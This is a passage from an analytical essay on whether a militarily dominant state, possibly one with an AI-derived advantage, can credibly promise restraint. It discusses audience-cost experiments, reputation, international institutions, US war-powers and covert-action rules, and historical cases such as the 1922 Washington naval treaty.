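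Sechser thinks Qaddafi resisted in 2011 because President Obama had ruled out sending ground troops, which showed him how limited American resolve was. Pauly thinks almost the opposite, that the Libyans were resigned to a war they could not avoid. Kusa's reply to Burns fits Pauly's explanation better, though Kusa was only one official and may not have shared Qaddafi's view.

### Iran, 2003 to 2025

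Iran made its first nuclear concession in 2003 without much assurance. Alarmed by the invasion of Iraq, it scaled back its work on a weapon. The concession was only partial, because Iran moved the programme underground and into activities it could more easily deny. Fear alone can evidently produce some concessions, and Pauly accepts that a target will take bigger risks to escape a worse punishment.

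The 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany went much further. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and stricter international inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Iran agreed to this only four years after Qaddafi's death, which suggests that a state that breaks one assurance may still be able to give another.

Pauly attributes this to how the Obama administration handled the talks. It separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and it agreed to legislation that limited Congress's oversight of sanctions relief. Iran began to negotiate seriously only after Israel, which might have attacked on its own, had decided against it for the time being. Other explanations are that Iran and the United States had both elected presidents who were more willing to deal, and that the agreement offered Iran large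 economic benefits. These changes came close together, so we can't tell from this case how much assurance contributed.

In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and reimposed the sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the agreement's limits. He objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and that its main restrictions would expire. Obama had left missiles and regional policy out so that Iran could believe his promise on the nuclear issue, but the omission gave Trump a reason to break that promise.

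From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages. By 2021 it was enriching some of its uranium to 60%, far above the agreement's 3.67% limit and most of the way to weapons grade. American and Iranian negotiators had been discussing a new agreement for about two months when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and military leaders in June 2025. The United States then bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

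The strikes are weaker evidence of a broken assurance than the withdrawal. By 2025 Iran had abandoned the agreement's limits, and Israel had never signed it or promised restraint. A defender of the strikes could say that Iran's conduct provoked them. Iranian officials could answer that Iran had complied with the agreement until the United States withdrew, and that negotiating had not protected Iran either.

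Iran was treated better when it kept to the limits than when it exceeded them, since sanctions are milder than bombs. But compliance brought much less than the agreement had offered, and a government making the same calculation today would have to set a higher value for a in the inequality.

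## Who would punish a dominant state for breaking its word?

When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Iran could do little about it except exceed the limits it had accepted. A rival facing a decisive military advantage could do even less. Any punishment for breaking a promise of restraint would therefore have to come from someone else, most likely the leading state's own voters or other governments.

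### Do voters care whether a leader keeps his word?

Audience costs are hard to observe in history because leaders who expect voters to punish a bluff avoid bluffing. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using imaginary crises in opinion surveys. Some respondents read that the president had stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others that he had threatened to intervene and then backed down. The United States didn't fight in either version, but the empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points.

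In early 2023, researchers ran a version of this experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 people in each country. Respondents penalised the empty threat in all seven, but the average penalty was about half that in the original. Party loyalty doesn't seem to protect a leader. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

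*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for the same penalty in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of it. One reason is that leaders seldom make threats clear enough for voters to catch them bluffing. They warn of grave consequences without naming a time or place, and can later say that the other side did something the threat didn't cover. Voters also care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. The study found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for not carrying out a threat.

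The survey results and the historical record can both be right. A survey can hold the policy constant and isolate the effect of inconsistency, whereas voters in a real crisis judge everything at once. If so, inconsistency is only a small part of what a leader has to fear from voters. Snyder and Borghard's reasons also seem to apply to promises. A pledge not to "exploit" an advantage leaves plenty of room to argue about what counts as exploitation, and hawks would presumably forgive a leader who broke the pledge by fighting if doves forgive leaders who back down from threats.

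### Promising to stay out, then going in

In his 1861 inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln promised not to invade the Southern states. After Southern forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April, he still wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June he was holding councils of war to authorise an attack there. Northern voters re-elected him in 1864. The South had fired first, so the attack was hardly exploitation, but the people with most reason to resent the broken promise had no vote in that election, just as a foreign rival never has a vote in the dominant state's elections.

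Levy, McKoy and colleagues noted in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that almost all research on audience costs concerned leaders who threaten force and then don't use it. If voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. The researchers tested this in summer 2014 on 2,226 Americans recruited online, who were younger, more educated and more often male than the general population.

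Everyone read that one country had invaded another. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and he then either sent troops or didn't. In two of the six versions, he said he had changed course because of new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with him.

| What the president first said | What he then did | Respondents who approved |
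|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| We will send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| We will send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| We will send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who took the same action after making different statements. Backing out of a threat lowered the president's approval by 22 points, while "backing in" after a promise to stay out lowered it by 12. When the president cited new information for backing in, the drop was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. This seriously weakens a promise of restraint, because a government that wants to attack can nearly always produce new intelligence, and voters can seldom check it.

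The researchers suggest two explanations for the smaller penalty. Respondents may have taken "we will stay out" to mean "for now". They were also more likely to assume that a president who went in had learned something new, even when the story didn't say so.

When the president backed in, the share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as when he backed out of a threat. But the share who thought him incompetent rose by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 for backing out, which may explain why they punished him less for backing in. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes research finding that voters judge leaders more by their apparent competence than by how they manage the nation's reputation. A leader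 who broke a promise and won easily might look very competent.

Even the 12-point penalty is uncertain. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, reports a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021. Respondents again punished the president for backing out, but they supported one who backed in no less than one who had been consistent. A similar experiment by Quek, published in 2017, did find a penalty for breaking a commitment to peace. The penalty may depend on the period or on what else is in the news, in which case a rival couldn't count on it years ahead.

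None of these presidents exploited anything. In the story Levy and colleagues used, the president went in to help a country that had been invaded, which many voters would think decent. Voters might be much harsher towards a leader who subjugated a rival that had done nothing. There is some evidence that moral objections restrain even a very strong state. A commentary in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Chamberlain's book mentions Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman's argument that Americans are so averse to killing civilians that adversaries deliberately put civilians in harm's way.

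But voters who object to conquest would object whether or not their leader had promised to avoid it, so the rival would learn more from their views on conquest than from their views on broken promises. It would also have to consider how they would feel about a quick, successful war with few losses. Levy and colleagues did not say in their story how the fighting ended, and coercion might involve no fighting for voters to notice.

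### Does the other side notice the penalty?

A penalty can reassure the rival only if the rival knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country in a dispute with the United States over a US base. In some versions the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others he did nothing without having made a threat. Respondents judged whether his own people would approve of how he handled the dispute.

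The empty threat reduced the share who expected approval by 28.6 percentage points. Whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship made no detectable difference, although a dictator's subjects cannot vote him out. Takei and colleagues conclude that dictators can also commit themselves by making threats. But respondents may simply have assumed that foreigners would react as they themselves would.

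The historical evidence is less encouraging. Takei and colleagues cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012), who found that Khrushchev didn't take American domestic politics seriously into account during the Cuban missile crisis. Snyder and Borghard likewise think that authoritarian governments don't perceive audience costs the way the theory requires. An authoritarian rival might therefore place little extra trust in an American president's promise, even if breaking it would hurt the president politically at home.

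### A record and an asset

Foreign governments can punish a dominant state for breaking a promise by refusing to trust it again. They use a state's past conduct to predict what it will do next, and a state they trust can make agreements that a distrusted state can't. A dominant state may keep an inconvenient promise to protect this advantage, but it has this incentive only if other governments act on their predictions.

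In a May 2024 experiment, a sample of 1,515 American adults, representative by gender, race and party, read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment, either China's pledge of a peaceful rise or Japan's military restraint since the Second World War. All then rated how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4.

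| Effect of learning about the broken commitment | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in future commitments (1 to 4) | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Share likely to believe future commitments | −18 points | −5 points (could be chance) |

The buildup was the same in every version, so these differences reflect the broken commitment alone. In the China experiment by Cebul and colleagues, when China had broken its word to Vietnam, it had also behaved more aggressively, so it is harder to tell what caused the loss of confidence.

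Respondents who had lost faith in China's word showed little sign of punishing its government. They trusted it somewhat less, but they were not detectably less willing to work with it on shared concerns, and their support for its change of policy did not fall detectably. There is little reason to expect governments to be stricter, because a survey respondent loses nothing by refusing to cooperate, whereas a real government would lose the benefits of cooperation.

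The much smaller effect for Japan, an American ally, suggests that a leading state's friends may be the least likely to discipline it, even though it values their cooperation most. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) found similar leniency in wartime Afghanistan, where violence by foreign forces clearly reduced support for those forces, while violence by the Taliban hardly affected attitudes towards the Taliban.

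### Does reputation matter at all?

Some political scientists doubt that governments rely much on reputation. Jonathan Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, argued that observers attribute conduct they dislike to a state's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. A rival would welcome a dominant state's restraint, and so would conclude that the state had no choice. On this view, restraint would do little to improve the state's reputation with its rival, though bad behavior could still damage it.

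In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge the other side by its present power and interests and pay little attention to its record. Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western leaders took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew. If leaders judge promises the same way, a rival will focus on what the leading state could gain from attacking and give little weight to its years of good behavior.

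Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) answered the sceptics in *Revisiting Reputation*, finding that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They argue that sceptics who study crises look too late, because by then reputation has affected which states others challenge.

This is good evidence that past conduct matters, but it concerns a reputation for resolve. Levy and colleagues quote Jervis's 1991 complaint that scholars had said "almost nothing" about a reputation for keeping promises, and they thought little had changed by 2015. The two reputations can conflict. A state that gives way in a dispute may reassure a frightened rival but encourage an opportunistic one. Leaders who accept Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding may avoid concessions that would show restraint.

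### When the leading state no longer needs a good name

A reputation is worth protecting only if its owner expects to need it. Suppose other states' cooperation is worth s a year to the leading state, and they would withdraw it for ever, starting next year, if the state broke its promise. If next year counts for 0.9 as much as this year, the total loss is

s × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9s

In the earlier example, an aggressive leader gained 60 by exploiting the advantage. If cooperation is worth 8 a year, the leader would lose 72 by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise. If the advantage reduces the value of cooperation to 2 a year, the leader would lose only 18, so it breaks the promise. A decisive advantage could have this effect because the leading state no longer needs allies to protect it and can demand some of what it used to buy.

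Other governments must also be willing to punish a dominant state that breaks its word. Each has reason to let another go first, because the state has just shown that it will exploit countries that cannot defend themselves.

Allies still have some power to resist. Research by Gibler (2008) and by Crescenzi and colleagues (2012) suggests that states find it harder to form alliances after breaking commitments. Subjugating the rival could also weaken existing alliances, since the allies would have lost their common enemy and might wonder whether they were next. Losing allies matters most if the leading state depends on them for bases or materials it can't get elsewhere. An ally that depends on the leading state for its own defence has much less freedom to object.

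Trade gives foreigners more leverage over the leading state, but only while it needs their goods and markets more than they need its own. When business is good, foreigners also find it easy to overlook a broken promise made to somebody else. The respondents who distrusted China's commitments but would still work with its government may have reasoned this way.

Legitimacy may keep its value longer. Even a state that can win any war would rather have others cooperate willingly than police them all. If it crushed a rival it had promised to leave alone, other governments would learn that compliance doesn't protect them and would have little reason to give in to threats. The leading state would then have to use force more often, though that prospect would deter it less if force had become very easy to use.

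Voters have one advantage over foreign governments in punishing a broken promise, because a new weapon makes other countries relatively weaker but doesn't take away anyone's vote. To escape domestic opposition, a leader would have to take the separate and more visible step of attacking the country's own institutions. But the experiments suggest that voters may not punish a leader who has a good excuse.

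The leading state may also worry that its dominance won't last. Suppose others have a 5% chance of catching up each year, and would then avenge a broken promise by inflicting a loss of 200. With the same weight on the future, the present value of the expected loss is about 62, just enough to outweigh a gain of 60. If the yearly chance is 1%, it is only about 17.

The threat of later revenge can backfire, however, because exploiting the advantage may be the surest way to stop others from catching up. If an attack would also remove the danger of revenge, a leader who fears losing the advantage has more reason to use it quickly. Uncertainty about how long dominance will last encourages restraint only if the leader believes that someone could still take revenge after an attack on the rival.

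### Does restraint under constraint predict anything?

Even if all these penalties failed, the leading state might still keep its promise because it does not want to break it. The rival would then have to predict the leading state's conduct from its record, most of which comes from a time when breaking the promise would have been dangerous.

Suppose a restrained state has a 95% chance of behaving well while others can punish it, and an aggressive one has a 90% chance because it fears retaliation. If a rival is initially 50% confident that the state is restrained, seeing it behave well should raise that confidence to only about 51%. Seeing it behave badly should lower the rival's confidence to about 33%, since an aggressive state is twice as likely to behave badly. The rival can therefore reasonably give more weight to one breach than to one kept promise.

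A long record of good behavior is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of twenty years of good behavior were an independent test, the rival's confidence would rise to about 75%. But an aggressive state that decides an attack is too dangerous this year will probably decide the same next year, so twenty years of peace under the same constraint may be little more informative than one.

The rival can learn more from how the leading state treats countries that already cannot punish it. If that state keeps inconvenient bargains with small neighbours when no ally, court or trading partner would punish it for breaking them, it is less likely to be acting out of fear. But small neighbours seldom threaten a great power's position, so it gives up little by leaving them alone. A state might treat them well for decades and still decide that a rival capable of catching up was too dangerous to spare.

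## Can laws and institutions bind the strongest state?

The winner of a great war can be so strong that no other state can stop it from doing as it likes. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) calls this a windfall of power and writes that the winner can dominate the other states, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or build an order they will accept. Building an order is difficult because weaker states suspect that the winner will dominate or abandon them anyway. Ikenberry argues that Britain after 1815 and the United States after both world wars tried to calm these fears by proposing institutions that would limit their own power too.

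### What the winner gets in return

He explains this restraint as a trade in which the leading state gives up some of what it could take by force now and, in return, weaker states commit to rules that suit it and may outlast its superiority.

This trade makes most sense if the leading state expects its lead to fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it could dominate others and extract 10 a year until it lost its lead, then nothing, or receive 6 a year indefinitely from an order that others accept. If it values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, the order is worth 60. With a 10% chance of losing the lead each year, domination is worth about 53, so the state should build the order. If the chance is only 1%, domination is worth about 92, more than the order. A state that can stop anyone from catching up therefore has less reason to prepare for its own decline.

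Ikenberry thinks a large lead makes it easier for the leading state to trade limits on its power for weaker states' cooperation, because it has more to offer and they are more eager for protection. That may be true of the victors he studied, none of which could expect to stay dominant forever.

In Ikenberry's account, institutions hold the leading state to the bargain partly because leaving them is difficult and the state would lose by doing so. They also let weaker states see how policy is developing and try to influence it. Lascurettes (2021) quotes a later book in which Ikenberry wrote that after 1945 weaker states had "institutionalized access" to the exercise of American power. Ikenberry compares the effect to that of a constitution, which stops a party that wins one election from using its victory to shut the losers out permanently.

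As Glaser (2019) explains, the political scientist David Lake sees authority as an exchange in which the dominant state provides order and weaker states give it compliance and legitimacy. On this view, the dominant state must restrain itself to keep its authority, because weaker states would have little reason to obey willingly if it turned its strength on them.

Glaser finds little sign of willing obedience in American alliances. The United States sometimes had to threaten to abandon its allies or withdraw forces to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it complained for decades that they spent too little on defence. If power and mutual advantage hold these alliances together, the United States has less authority to lose by behaving badly than Lake thinks.

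### The strongest state keeps the exit

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions can really limit a dominant state's power. Glaser takes up this objection and argues that when the stakes are high enough, the immediate gains from breaking an agreement outweigh the later damage to the dominant state's reputation and to rules it finds useful.

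Suppose the leading state would lose 20 by breaking an institution's rules. It will then follow them in a trade dispute worth 5 and in a quarrel over bases worth 15, and it may build up an excellent record of compliance. But it will still break them to exploit a military advantage worth 60, which is the case the rival is worried about.

Schweller's examples include President Eisenhower's refusal to back Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956 and President Nixon's opening to China without consulting Japan. They show the United States overriding its allies' wishes, but Glaser admits that they don't quite address Ikenberry's main claim that institutions protect weaker states from the dominant one.

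West Germany after the Second World War is a more relevant case. Britain and France worried that a purely European institution would not contain it once it had recovered and rearmed, so they wanted American power in Europe as well. This was an unusually hard test for any institution, because Germany had recently conquered much of the continent. But the solution also required an outside power stronger than West Germany, and a rival facing a state with a decisive military advantage has no stronger power to turn to.

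Brooks and Wohlforth apply the objection to the whole international system. *World Out of Balance* (2008) argues that the constraints described in theories of international relations generally do not apply when one state dominates. Stuenkel (2015) explains that they expected these constraints to largely stop working once power was concentrated beyond a certain threshold, because other states would lose too much by resisting the dominant one. They had in mind the United States of the time, which still had to fear Russian nuclear weapons, so a state with a decisive advantage would be well past their threshold.

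Ikenberry, by contrast, notes that after the Soviet threat disappeared, the American alliances survived and hardly anyone tried to form a coalition against the United States. He takes this as evidence that institutions had reassured America's partners. But he acknowledges a rival explanation, that American power was too great for balancing to work. The lack of resistance alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

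Even if institutions protect their members, the rival will probably not be a member. Glaser points out that the Soviet Union was never in NATO and that China is now a target of American alliances in Asia. Ikenberry offers a partial answer, arguing that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. If so, the limits an alliance places on its members can also reassure outsiders. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads and could have survived misjudging the West.

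### Asking the Security Council

An institution that cannot stop a powerful state may still help others judge its intentions. Thompson (2006) argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that such states often take plans for coercion to international organisations, even when they could act alone, because of the information this gives foreign leaders and their publics. A neutral institution, meaning one whose members have varied and representative interests, informs them about the state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy, which affects how much support they offer.

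Going to the UN Security Council takes time and exposes a state's plan to governments that may dislike it. The Council may also approve something narrower than the state wanted. These drawbacks matter less to a state with limited aims. Suppose a state values foreign support at 4, and values what it gives up by keeping to a narrow mandate at 1 if it wants only to reverse an invasion, but at 6 if it wants to take over the invader's country. It gains by asking only if its aims are limited, so others can infer limited aims from a request. If the state were so strong that it valued foreign support at only 0.5, it wouldn't ask even with limited aims, and others could no longer infer its aims from whether it asked.

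Thompson's *Channels of Power* (2010) follows American policy towards Iraq through two wars. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush worked through the United Nations and obtained the Security Council's authorisation for the war of 1991. The coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. George W. Bush's administration also went to the Council in 2002, but in March 2003 it invaded Iraq without explicit approval and overthrew Saddam.

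An observer who judged American aims by the Council's decisions would have done fairly well in both cases. The United States had a limited aim only in the war with a mandate, as we would expect from Thompson's argument. But going to the UN in 2002 did not commit the United States to keep working through it, and the Council could not stop it from going to war without a mandate.

The difference between the two wars has several possible explanations, and two cases are too few to separate them. The Soviet Union's collapse between the wars left the United States with fewer constraints, an explanation that would fit Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. But Iraq had just annexed Kuwait in 1990, which made approval much easier to win, and the attacks of September 2001 had changed what American leaders were willing to do before the second war.

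China and Russia can both veto resolutions of the UN Security Council, so a promise never to attack either of them without the Council's approval would amount to a promise never to attack them. Such a promise would be easier to check than a vaguer pledge, because anyone could tell whether the leading state had obtained approval. But the leading state could still ignore a veto, just as it could break any other promise.

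### Weak commitments and the price of joining

Martin takes a middle position, calling most international institutions weak commitments because the consequences they attach to cheating deter some states but not all. Military alliances are an example. She cites the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds's finding that allies break their commitments about 25% of the time in war.

A weak commitment can become more useful if joining it also imposes a burden. In the version of Martin's game with a penalty of 5, breaking the promise was worth 5 to either type of state, while keeping it was worth 6 to a reliable one. To keep out only the unreliable states, the members have to set the burden of joining between 5 and 6. At 5.5, a reliable state still gains 0.5 by joining, but an unreliable one would lose 0.5 and stays away. At 4, unreliable states have a reason to join too, and at 7, nobody joins.

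A decisive advantage would make this arrangement fail. If breaking the promise were worth 60 instead of 10, even the reliable state would break it and accept the penalty, so no entrance fee could identify states that will keep the promise.

The studies Martin reviews differ on how much institutions matter. Jana von Stein examined an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty that bars certain currency restrictions, and concluded that it screened out states that would have struggled to comply but added hardly any constraint. Yoram Haftel, by contrast, found that foreign investment responded to investment treaties only when both governments had ratified them, so investors apparently cared about the commitment and not just the signing.

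Peacekeeping is closer to the security problem. Peacekeepers usually carry light arms and cannot do much to either side if fighting resumes, so it is puzzling that they help. Martin and Page Fortna suggest that a government shows it means to keep the peace by letting foreign troops in to watch it. They tested this on 64 cases from civil wars between 1989 and 1997 and found substantial support, though the results were weaker when they compared peacekeeping with peace agreements without it. A leading state could send a similar signal by admitting foreign monitors, but unlike that state, a government in a civil war hasn't already won, and it makes a real sacrifice by letting outsiders in.

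Existing members of the World Trade Organization decide what applicants must give up, and Martin reports that they have demanded more from applicants who could gain a lot by joining and then cheating. But the dominant state is usually a founder and helps write its own terms. Ikenberry concedes that after 1945 the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible.

### Can a democracy bind itself?

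Ikenberry expects democracies to be better than autocracies at this kind of commitment. In 1815 a proposal for a general guarantee of security failed, mainly because the governments involved could not bind themselves. Tsar Alexander I, for example, ran Russian foreign policy personally and rather eccentrically, so a Russian promise was reliable only until he changed his mind.

A democratic leader needs the support of more people than an autocrat does. In the United States, a president needs Congress for money and legislation, and the two argue in public, so foreign governments can often see a policy change coming and lobby against it. If different parties control the White House and Congress, a president who wants to break a promise may also face opponents with a political interest in stopping him.

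The same divisions also make promises hard to give. Woodrow Wilson had ambitious plans for institutions to keep the peace after the First World War, but the Senate never approved the treaty that contained them. Ikenberry blames Wilson's stubbornness and missed opportunities more than the structure of American politics. Still, a rival could wait a long time for the Senate to ratify a promise of restraint.

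Elections also replace the people who made the promise. This is a regular, lawful form of the type shift that Patell and Guest describe, and it may bring in a president with very different aims every four years. A treaty does not necessarily bind the new president. President George W. Bush, for example, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Autocrats change their minds too, but not on a schedule known in advance.

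### War powers and covert action

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited uses of force on their own authority under Article II. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to continue.

Patell and Guest describe how successive administrations have interpreted these limits. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the 60-day limit did not apply to its air campaign in Libya because the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". In 2018 the first Trump administration decided that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The second Trump administration took a similar view of the strikes on Iran in 2025, though some members of Congress disagreed. It justified the strikes partly as the defence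 of another country, and Patell and Guest warn that a future government could use the same argument to exploit a decisive advantage on behalf of an ally.

The resolution's timetable matters more than these precedents, because it works only if Congress can still stop a war after two months. If a cyberattack disabled a rival's nuclear forces in an afternoon, the president could report it on time, but the attack would already be over.

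Covert action leaves the president even more room to act. American law defines it as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the American role becoming apparent or publicly acknowledged. According to Patell and Guest, the president must notify the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving such an operation and before it begins, with several exceptions.

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president may inform only the "Gang of Eight", who are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees.
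- If the president gives no prior notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Presidents and Congress have disagreed about what "timely" means.
- After 180 days, the president can go on withholding the information from the full committees by telling the Gang of Eight that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

Patell and Guest think that each exception could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. That slightly overstates the problem when eight of its senior members know, but those eight can't debate a secret in public. Their knowledge doesn't reassure the rival either, because the rival can't find out whether any of them objected. Ikenberry's case for democracies depends on policy being visible, and even an open government hides a covert attack.

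### Proposals to tighten the rules

Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require consultation before the United States uses force against a foreign state. Members could then object to a first strike, which Patell and Guest define as a pre-emptive attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president who went ahead over their objections would probably suffer greater political damage.

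A consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, the War Powers Consultation Act, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An automated attack might involve no soldiers and take an hour, so this definition would miss it. Congress enacted neither this bill nor two broader ones, from 2021 and 2023. Patell and Guest suspect that a narrow consultation requirement would have a better chance than a bill that gave Congress the final decision or tried to reform arms exports at the same time.

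Consulting Congress protects the rival only if enough members would object to an attack. Congress can be more hostile to a foreign government than the president is, and members who believed the rival was about to strike might urge the president to attack first.

For covert action, Patell and Guest propose replacing the requirement for "timely" notice with a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day exception, and notifying more committees when an operation could amount to a use of force. A rough calculation shows how much wider notice might help. Suppose each member told of a planned attack has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, and the leader would lose 40 if it were exposed. With eight members, the chance of exposure is about 34% and the expected loss is about 13. With forty members, the chance rises to 87% and the expected loss to 35. That is a large improvement, but an aggressive leader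 who would gain 60 would still attack. Real members' decisions to leak would also be less independent, since they hear the same briefing and risk prosecution if they leak it.

Most members of those committees might never learn the details of some of the most alarming weapons. The Department of Defense protects its most sensitive technologies in Special Access Programs, and the Secretary of Defense can classify a programme as "waived", which restricts information about it to the chair, the ranking member and two staff of each relevant committee. Patell and Guest propose barring this status for weapons derived from AI. They also propose that the department declare it will use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee Special Access Programs, take part in diplomacy with rivals.

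More people in Washington would then know about the weapons, but the rival would still have to take the government's word for what was in the secret programmes. Patell and Guest also warn that a rival could take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming. They accept this risk because they think the rules would be weak evidence of a decisive advantage, but a rival already looking for signs of a breakthrough might give the rules more weight.

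Appointments are easier to arrange. A president could give important military posts to people whose careers show that they care about other countries' sovereignty. But foreign governments may know little about these officials, and the next president can dismiss them.

Rules for the government's own use of AI would last longer if changing them required a public process. Developers often write a model specification, a document that describes how they want an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that the government adopt specifications that protect other countries' sovereignty, audit any removal of those protections and restrict access to systems without them. They expect these measures to be only a minor obstacle to a government that wanted to break its promise. Getting the systems to follow such a specification is a separate, technical problem. Spending money on that problem would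 be weak evidence of restraint, because the government has its own reasons for wanting AI systems to follow instructions.

Patell and Guest hope that several of these safeguards together might be enough, though they don't expect any one of them to be. How much each additional safeguard helps depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, and each of three safeguards would stop an unlawful attack half the time, only one attack in eight gets past all three. But consultation, notification and rules for using AI all depend on a president who obeys the law and officials who refuse to help him break it, so they could fail together. If they always do, half the attacks get through, the same as with one safeguard.

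## What happened when leading states offered restraint?

Nobody has yet tried most of the safeguards that Patell and Guest propose, but leading states have offered restraint before. The United States was the leading state in all five cases below, and treaty texts and declassified records show fairly clearly what it offered and how its rival responded.

### The Washington naval treaty, 1922

In 1921 the American lead over Japan was mostly in shipbuilding capacity. An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, estimates that Japan had 55% as many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time) as the United States, but a gross domestic product only 18% as large. The United States had a large building programme under way that Japan could not afford to match for long.

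In November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing to scrap 30 American capital ships, totalling 845,740 tons, if Britain and Japan would scrap ships too. Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction, and the United States had already spent about $330 million on those fifteen.

The treaty of February 1922 obliged five naval powers to abandon their capital-ship programmes and capped their fleets, according to San Diego State University's copy of the text. The caps followed a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The treaty limited aircraft carriers separately, according to a U.S. Navy history.

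| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

If capital ship tonnage had been proportional to the size of each economy, Japan would have had about 95,000 tons to America's 525,000. But Japanese naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage, the minimum they thought they needed to defeat a fleet crossing the Pacific.

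A further concession made the 60% limit easier for Japan to accept. In Article XIX (copy at the National Library of New Zealand), the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their existing fortifications and naval bases unchanged in much of the Pacific. The article covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have had no strong base within thousands of miles, but the agreement hardly weakened the defence of California. Japan could also check that the Americans were complying, because battleships and fortresses take years to build and are hard to hide.

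According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, thought the limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to reduce their fleet and so become less of a threat. His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, also considered American industry, but concluded that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as it could.

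Japan may have accepted for reasons that had little to do with trust. An arms race would have strained its economy badly. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60% if he held out. He was also giving up less than it seemed, because Congress was tired of paying for battleships and might never have let the navy finish them all.

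The limits on capital ships lasted almost fifteen years. In the 1930 London treaty, the powers agreed not to start any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). By then officers who shared Katō Kanji's view were gaining influence in Japan. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required, and at the end of 1936 it was free to build what it liked.

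Meanwhile, the powers had shifted their competition to other types of ship. The treaty allowed each power to turn two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, two Japanese carriers begun as capital ships, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, but its military lead was less overwhelming than that monopoly suggests. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in response.

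In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and send inspectors everywhere. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

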